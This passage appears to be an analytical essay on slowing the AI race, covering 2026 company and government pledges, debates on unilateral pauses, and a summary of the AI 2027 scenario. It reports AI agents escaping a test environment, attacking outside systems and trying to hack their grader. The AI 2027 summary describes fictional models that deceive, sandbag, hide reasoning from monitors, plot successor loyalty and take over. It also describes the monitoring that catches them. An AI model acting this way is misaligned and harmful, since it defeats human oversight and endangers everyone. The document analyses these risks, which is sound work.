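| Prisoner's dilemma: slowing down | 3 | 1 |
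| Prisoner's dilemma: racing | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: slowing down | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: racing | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 2, although they could have had 3. In the assurance game, a company does best by doing the same as its rival, so both may race just because each fears the other will. With these numbers, a company does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. It is harder to be that confident about a larger group. If a company has four rivals and each is independently 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is 41%.

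In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to punish cheating, because a company gains by racing even if it trusts its rival to slow down. Convincing evidence that everyone else is slowing down may be enough in an assurance game.

Katja Grace argued in 2023 that the AI race may not be a dilemma. She compared it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice and drown along with the rest. If the AI race is like this, a selfish person who understands the situation should walk, whatever the others do.

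Suppose a company that races and wins has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. If it holds back, its rival no longer has to hurry, and wins with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If the company values the rival's success 0.6 times as much as its own, holding back is worth 0.54 and racing is worth 0.5, so it should hold back even if no one promises to do the same. But if the rival would hurry anyway and had only a 50% chance, holding back would be worth 0.3, and the company would race. Grace's argument is strongest for people who think that racing is very dangerous, that a rival's victory would be tolerable, and that the rival would slow down if it no longer had to hurry.

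The US government saw a Chinese victory in the AI race as intolerable, which corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the race model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

### July: the employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, was signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They warned that AI research might soon be automated, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

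They wanted the option to slow down, but did not promise to use it or ask anyone else to slow down yet. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls this option "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, treats it as a separate need from making AI safer and from measuring the risk.

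The signatures had some value by themselves. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This matters in an assurance game, where each player has to know that the others would also prefer to slow down. Schulman wanted companies to begin designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, added that only an international scheme would work and that a badly designed one could make things worse.

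### September: OpenAI's appeal

In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a large step towards AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

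Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), he also wrote that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but that this won't be enough without international coordination and enforceable safety standards.

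OpenAI announced on the same day that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the company's AI agents were now doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. Two days later, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A reader could reasonably take these announcements as evidence for Pachocki's warning or as evidence that OpenAI wasn't acting on it.

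Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with much of this. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Bessent gave the government's view the same day: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

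### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted swarm, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

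His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, in a form that each side can verify.

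Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second raises legal problems because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei said it would need government support. The boards in Critch's scenario faced the same obstacle.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would continue to train models but take long enough to make them safe. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. In his view, today's models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would help only if researchers found good uses for it, which Hubinger's admission leaves uncertain.

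In response, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have desks, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI had already called for mandatory national safety requirements. But some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

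On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It refers only vaguely to future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

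### Promises and releases

By November the companies had endorsed much more than they had committed themselves to.

| Measure | What companies did | Position by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI committed to them | Anthropic had begun working with them |
| Controls and audits under the White House accord | Six companies signed | Voluntary |
| A slower pace across the industry | The four biggest labs endorsed it | Still a proposal |
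| Tools for slowing all developers together | Employees asked the US government to support them | Still a request |
| Agreement with China on pace | Amodei proposed it | A hotline for reporting incidents, but no limit on pace |

Developers kept releasing new models. By 18 November Google had released four in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). The newest of these ranked below two others, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to September's model.

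These releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and nobody outside the companies knows how quickly they would have moved otherwise. This is also the weakness of the endorsements, since nobody can show that a company broke a promise to go "slower" if the promise doesn't say how fast it may go. An evaluator could at least check a limit on the computing power in a training run, or a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to build the next.

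Amodei went a little further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He also said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. But he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he believed companies could build it safely.

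On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

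Anthropic's point matters because Pachocki and Amodei warn about a race to automate AI research, and a company can automate research with a model it never releases. Slower releases could even hide a faster race. They would also give a few executives exclusive access to the most capable AI, one of the conditions that Forethought thinks could make a coup possible.

### Should one company stop alone?

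If everyone is waiting for everyone else, one company could stop first. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander argued against demanding this, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). SURA's supporters say that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue. They also say that its employees should resign, including those who work on safety, and that a country that takes alignment seriously should restrict AI even if others won't.

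Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the most safety-minded companies first build the largest lead they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and use the whole lead to make one AI safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. If the safety-minded companies stop now, they will have no lead to use.

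The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues for a larger lead on the same grounds as the race model in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He says that monitoring and delay cost money, so only a company that is comfortably ahead can afford them, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and all of them would then take more risks.

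In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, his reply of 3 November, Geoffrey Irving (2026) says that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea and admitted this deep in his essay. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and defines the pause to suit the way its teams work. It moves researchers to work on alignment and on improving existing products rather than dismissing them. If its rivals don't pause too, it resumes training.

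An example with invented figures shows how much the condition matters. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% if the leader keeps racing and 15% if everybody pauses. If nobody else joins, a short trial pause raises the chance to 45% because the leader loses part of its lead, and a permanent pause raises it to 60% because less careful companies take the lead. The trial pause then reduces the overall risk if there is more than a 17% chance that the others will join, while the permanent pause needs a chance of more than 44%. Someone who finds a permanent unilateral stop reckless could therefore still consistently support a trial.

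Alexander could answer that a company should promise to pause if the others do, which puts none of its lead at risk. Irving thinks this may be harder to arrange than it looks. The company would later have to decide whether ambiguous evidence about its rivals meets the condition, and companies rarely act on such evidence. An actual pause is easier for others to recognise, but the company must still judge whether their response is good enough for it to stay paused.

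Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause. But he doubts that reasonable ways of stopping would weaken the fallback. Researchers who resign and explain why, for example, may make other companies more careful and governments more likely to act. Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people worry far too much about stopping AI for too long, because the danger of doing too little is much larger and a society that wanted AI's benefits would probably remember to start again. That is a good answer to people who fear losing those benefits, but it doesn't address Alexander's fear that the careful companies will stop while the others continue.

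Buterin objects to Plan C itself. Its supporters reason that powerful AI is dangerous and they are the good people, so they should build it first. But people on every side of a conflict tend to believe they are the good ones, and if each side follows the same reasoning, the result is the race they all fear. Buterin says he learned from Alexander's own earlier essays to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest argument, over methods like violence that work equally well for anyone.

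Alexander replied that he had put a mutual pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second. He wrote that failed bargaining doesn't mean the better side should surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offers a different comparison. In it, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that defeated the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the citizens' militia.

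The analogies differ on who bears the risk. Ukraine's army defends people who would otherwise be under attack, whereas a company that builds superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it. Pace's comparison is closer in that respect, but it assumes a government that can stop both groups. Alexander wants a fallback because no such government exists.

Plan C also depends on an assumption in the race model, that a leader always converts its lead into as much safety as the lead allows. A real company would have to recognise the critical moment, stop while it was winning, and keep its investors and its government from objecting. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to do this. OpenAI's partial pause in August shows that a company can stop some work after a frightening incident, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would stop for months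 when success seemed closest.

### Who gains if everyone slows down

Most of the people calling for a slower race are ahead in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu reported that in its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

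Chinese critics made a similar complaint about the United States. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes frighten us", 2026) argued that a follower who slows down will never catch up, and that compulsory standards and outside audits would turn the leaders' position into law. It also argued that Pachocki's essay contradicts itself by giving defence against other people's AI as the strongest reason for training smarter models quickly. Someone who believes both that he must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, the article argued, can act only on the first belief.

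A slowdown could freeze the ranking or let followers catch up, depending on its design. Suppose the leader is twice as capable as a follower, and both double their capability every six months. A rule that allows one doubling a year would keep the follower half as capable as the leader while it lasted. A ceiling at the leader's present level would let the follower catch up in six months. Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress resemble the first rule. He says that coordination could provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so the critics have read him correctly on this point.

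A leader may need such a reassurance before it agrees to anything, since it has reason to refuse a rule that wipes out its advantage. But followers have reason to refuse a rule that preserves that advantage. Buterin notes that anyone who expects AI to be as important as the industrial revolution will want it shared, not dominated by a few people in one country. Leaders might have to offer followers something in return, such as access to safe models or a share of the profits. In Rehm's fishing games, a fund to compensate the losers worked better than a rule that expelled them.

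As with O'Sullivan's charge, self-interest doesn't make the warning false. A company that admits embedded evaluators at least takes on a burden, while one that asks for government action gives up very little. New York legislator Alex Bores warned that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, so their lobbying on the laws they claim to want is worth watching.

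### Agreements between governments

Bessent's objection applies only to a pause by one side. The dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks people who answer every proposal for a mutual pause by asking what happens when China doesn't pause. It also acknowledges the serious worry that China might refuse to agree, or agree and then secretly cheat. A pause on training would not require either country to switch off the chatbots people already use.

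An agreement between states requires enough trust to begin, a way to verify what others are doing, and enforcement that makes cheating unattractive. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could build trust and keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it wouldn't let either side verify how fast the other is training new models.

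Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

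Two more proposals followed that month. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office described its aims in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

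| Proposal | Trust | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China hotline | Reports of incidents | None | None |
| Paris Call | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| Manchester Compact | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Independent checks | Left open |
| UN framework | Rules common to all countries | Independent oversight | Left open |

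Amodei would combine talks with continued American export controls on China. Controls that slow a rival don't require its consent, and in the race model they increase the leader's lead. They may also increase enmity, which reduces the leader's safety. For example, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on what the two countries prefer. If each would rather slow down whenever the other does, inspectors who can reliably confirm that both are complying might be enough. If each would still prefer to race in secret, the agreement also needs penalties. Suppose a country gains 10 by cheating and loses 30 if caught. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is more than one in three. Without a penalty, it is worthwhile however good the inspectors are. Bessent's remark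 that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead shows how much the United States fears being the only one to slow down, but not whether it would keep racing if it could be sure that China had stopped.

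## AI 2027: one scenario with two endings

People can escape one of these traps and fall into another. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, tells a detailed story in which a race to build superintelligence ends either in an AI takeover or in rule by a small committee. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They started in the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and began again many times. This led them to the ending in which people lose control. They then returned to the last big decision in the story and wrote a more hopeful alternative.

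### How the story reaches a vote

OpenBrain, an invented American company, leads the field. It concentrates on AI that can do AI research, because faster research helps with everything else and it wants to beat its American competitors and DeepCent, an invented Chinese rival. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has sped up its progress on algorithms by 50%. In January 2027 Agent-2 raises that progress to three times the original speed. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, so OpenBrain keeps it inside the company. Only about 250 researchers and officials, and some Chinese spies, know what it can do. The secrecy suits OpenBrain, which wants its best model for its own research, but Congress and the public can't respond to a danger they don't know about. A law requiring companies to report what their internal models can do would have changed this.

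China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is falling behind. In February its spies and hackers steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenBrain's defences could keep out criminals but not a determined state, partly because the company had avoided security measures that would slow its research. By August DeepCent is only two months behind. Better security would have given OpenBrain a longer lead and more time to deal with what happens next.

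In March OpenBrain gives up its best way of checking on its models, which is reading their reasoning. Earlier models reasoned in words, but Agent-3 reasons in long lists of numbers, which carry more information but can't be read by people. The change makes the model more capable, and that is hard for a company in a race to turn down. Agent-3 flatters its users and sometimes hides its failures. After further training, people catch it lying less often, but nobody knows whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Researchers would have a better chance of finding out if it still reasoned in words.

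By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at about 50 times human speed. Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at hard tasks, but rewarded honesty only where someone could check it, so it cares about advancing AI research and treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers then notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been holding back. Tools that monitor its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think a real company might well fail to catch such a model.

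The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. A whistleblower leaks its memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Those who want to continue say that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could hand the lead to China. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the result. Clearer evidence might have persuaded them, as might an agreement with China that removed their fear of losing the lead. China had already suggested talks, but American officials preferred to try to increase their lead.

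### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 becomes more careful. It designs Agent-5 to gather power and keep the world safe for Agent-4. In November China's leader, alarmed by evidence that AI may be misaligned, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and the president agrees. The offer is one of the last chances to avoid the takeover.

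After that, people hand over control because each step benefits them. Officials who take Agent-5's advice do better than those who refuse it. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries let AI run more of their armed forces. The two systems then propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. People celebrate the treaty, but it is a bargain between the two AI systems, neither of which cares about people. Robot factories spread across the world, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons to make room for more factories.

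This is a treacherous turn like the one Bostrom described. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable while Agent-5 only has to reassure a committee that has already decided to trust it. It is harder to believe over the next two years, when hardly anyone with power anywhere in the world resists. Most of the public in the story dislikes AI, and Jedlička would expect them to do more about it.

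### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee shuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message each other in English. Several dozen outside experts join an alignment team of about ten specialists. The team questions separate copies about the same research, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its plans. The researchers try many training methods, read the results, and produce an aligned successor within about three months.

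OpenBrain loses its lead because of this caution. To win it back, the president uses emergency production powers to shut down the AI projects of the five next-largest American developers and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The rival chief executives cooperate because they get a place in the merged project. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and its orders override everyone else's. The merger makes up for the slowdown by removing the companies that could have kept OpenBrain in check, a danger Forethought had also warned about.

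Some of the committee's members dream of ruling the world, but two safeguards hold them back. Every member can see what the others ask the AI, and an AI that reasons in English can't easily hide a secret loyalty. Readable reasoning therefore protects people against a disloyal executive as well as a disloyal AI. However, neither safeguard gives people outside the committee a say in its decisions.

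The race with China resumes and again ends in a treaty. This time the American AI is loyal, but the Chinese AI secretly agrees to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. In 2030 China's government falls in a bloodless coup that the AI systems planned, and countries join a world government under American control. Poverty disappears and medicine improves enormously.

AI 2027 leaves open who rules in the long run. A member of the Oversight Committee who favoured democracy might expose a plot to Congress, which might then gain power and eventually return it to the public. But other members might cling to power because they feared that honest AI investigators would uncover their old crimes. By 2030 the members would probably know which of these had happened, even if nobody else did.

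An agreement with China could have prevented this second trap by removing the reason for the merger. Congress could also have decided before the crisis whose orders the AI should follow and who could overrule the committee. Both would have taken longer than the few weeks the committee thought it had. AI 2027 favors the vote to slow down but doesn't recommend the rest of this ending, which relies on luck and optimistic assumptions about alignment.

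### How AI shortens a year

The committee has so little time because the story assumes that AI greatly speeds up AI research. If AI makes research on algorithms *m* times as fast, a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes 12/*m* months. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. If we average the two rates, overall progress is (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast.

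| Date in the story | Speed-up in algorithm research | Time for a year's progress in algorithms | Time for a year's progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 8 months | 9.6 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 4 months | 6 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5 weeks | 9.5 weeks |
| September 2027 | 50 | 1 week | 2 weeks |

In AI 2027, algorithmic progress runs at 4 times its normal speed in March 2027 and 25 times in August. Adding up the monthly speed-ups gives about 9.4 years of normal progress in the first nine months of the year, two-thirds of it in August and September. Anyone who waits until August for better evidence will have missed most of the time available to act on it.

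This speed can't last, because research eventually runs into limits. If human researchers would take ten years to reach those limits, AI working 100 times faster would take about five weeks.

Experiments are a more immediate obstacle. At 50 times human speed, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. If a tenth of today's research time goes on things that AI can't speed up, research can never become more than ten times faster. For a 50-fold speed-up, that share must be no more than 2%. AI 2027 argues that a brilliant researcher needs fewer experiments. It predicts speed-ups above about 25-fold only if AI becomes much better than any person at choosing which experiments to run. Nobody yet knows how far good judgement can make up for limited computing power.

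### How the forecast has fared

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Someone can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still expect a later date, because the many later years can together be more likely.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. AI was also speeding up research less than they had predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

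Their expected dates then moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again shortened their forecasts slightly.

The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. At that speed, a year's normal progress takes about seven months. In the story, AI doesn't speed up progress this much until five months later.

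All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to build AI that it would choose over the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They want developers to pause or slow down, partly because they don't think companies are on track to align such systems.

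This revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were from 1.3 to 3 times its past rate. By the same calculation, AI's own contribution would be from 1.2 to 2.4. In the most aggressive version of the group's own model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4%. AI's contribution to research went from behind the story in February to ahead of it nine months later, so either progress jumped or the measure is unreliable. Several simpler methods that Lifland and colleagues tried still gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

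In October, Benjamin Todd compared the scenario with other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026.

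Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. That range comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, so it isn't an independent assessment. Revenue is easier to check. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

### The case for slow adoption

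The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as the scenario. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread gradually, because companies have to turn an invention into useful products and customers then have to change how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. People adopt new technology even more cautiously in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

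Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. They argue that a highly capable system is dangerous only if it has power, and that people can limit its power by restricting what it can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They oppose reserving AI for a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power and one failure could affect everyone. The committee in the slowdown ending is a good example of what they fear.

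The economy has so far behaved much as they predicted. Todd reports that workers used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and that AI still had no large effect on total output or employment in October 2026. But slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't hold OpenBrain back much, because it uses its own AI to develop better AI. Slow adoption would matter more later, when Agent-5 needs weapons and factories. In the story, two frightened governments provide these within a year or so, and armies that expect a war have more reason to hurry than hospitals do. The argument that adoption will be slow is therefore stronger for ordinary business than for an arms race.

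In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined several of the scenario's authors in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly all the mental work people do, but that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree, mainly about how soon such AI could arrive.

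Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, also expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. But he also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which would be close to the story's pace. His estimate is far below the AI Futures Project's, even though it allows an extra year.

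### What a slower pace would change

AI 2027 says that the events of 2027 could plausibly take five times as long. DeepCent would then be ten months behind instead of two. OpenBrain could spend three months replacing Agent-4 without losing its lead, so the president would have less reason to merge the companies. The replacement might take longer too, since AI does most of the work in the story. But courts, legislatures and diplomats don't work faster when AI does, so they would gain the most from the extra time. Over several years there would also be elections, and more people could learn what OpenBrain was building.

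Some of the story's conclusions would still hold. A country that is behind would still have reason to steal the leader's model, and a company would still be tempted to use unreadable reasoning if it worked better. Training could still reward a system for seeming honest where nobody could check whether it was. A merged project would still leave its leaders without a rival to restrain them. The conclusion least likely to hold is that ten people would have to make the decision within a few weeks.

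### What a scenario can prove

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly, just as each premise lowered Carlsmith's total. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledged this but argued that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when each one is unlikely. Many different stories could end in the same two traps, so the low probability of this one is not evidence that the traps are unlikely.

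We also can't use the story to estimate how likely the traps are. The 6–4 votes are invented, and the slowdown ending was written specifically to keep people in control. AI 2027 compares predicting the later events to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. Correct predictions about revenue are weak evidence about whether a system like Agent-4 would scheme, because someone could accept every figure Todd checked and still expect OpenBrain's AI to be loyal.

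A detailed scenario is useful for finding the gaps in a plan. Readers who reject an ending can look for the step where the story goes wrong, and AI 2027 invites them to write their own version from that point. It also asks AI companies to write roughly ten pages explaining how they expect things to go well. A company that can't do this probably doesn't have a complete plan.

Events have already differed from the scenario in an important way, because in 2026 the heads of the leading companies themselves called for a slower pace. In the scenario, only the companies that are behind ask the government to slow the leader down, and by then it is too late.

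## Futures that look good and fall short

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 leaves people alive, well fed and much healthier, but their future may not be close to the best they could have had. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even a free, rich and peaceful future could miss most of the achievable value. People could prosper and keep the influence they lose in relative disempowerment, yet still choose a future far worse than the best one open to them. If AI then made that choice permanent, few of them would ever notice that they were trapped.

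### Measuring a future by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill rank possible futures from worst to best. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile, meaning only one outcome in 10,000 would be better. A near-best future, which they also call a eutopia, has at least 90% of a best feasible future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

They define these percentages by setting the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1, then comparing every other future with a gamble between the two. For example, a future has a value of 0.3 if getting it for certain would be as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A mostly-great future must therefore be at least as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

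The method works for any moral view that can rank all such gambles consistently. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on most plausible views of this kind, few futures would be even mostly great unless people made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones.

### What could go wrong in utopia

"No Easy Eutopia" uses a "common-sense utopia" as its test case. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most of us would be delighted to leave such a world to our descendants.

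People have often lived among grave wrongs without recognising them. In many slave-owning societies, it was far from obvious that slavery was wrong. People today disagree about which practices are gravely wrong. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and animal advocates point to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms. They may not all be right, but a society that overlooked no grave wrongs would be unusual.

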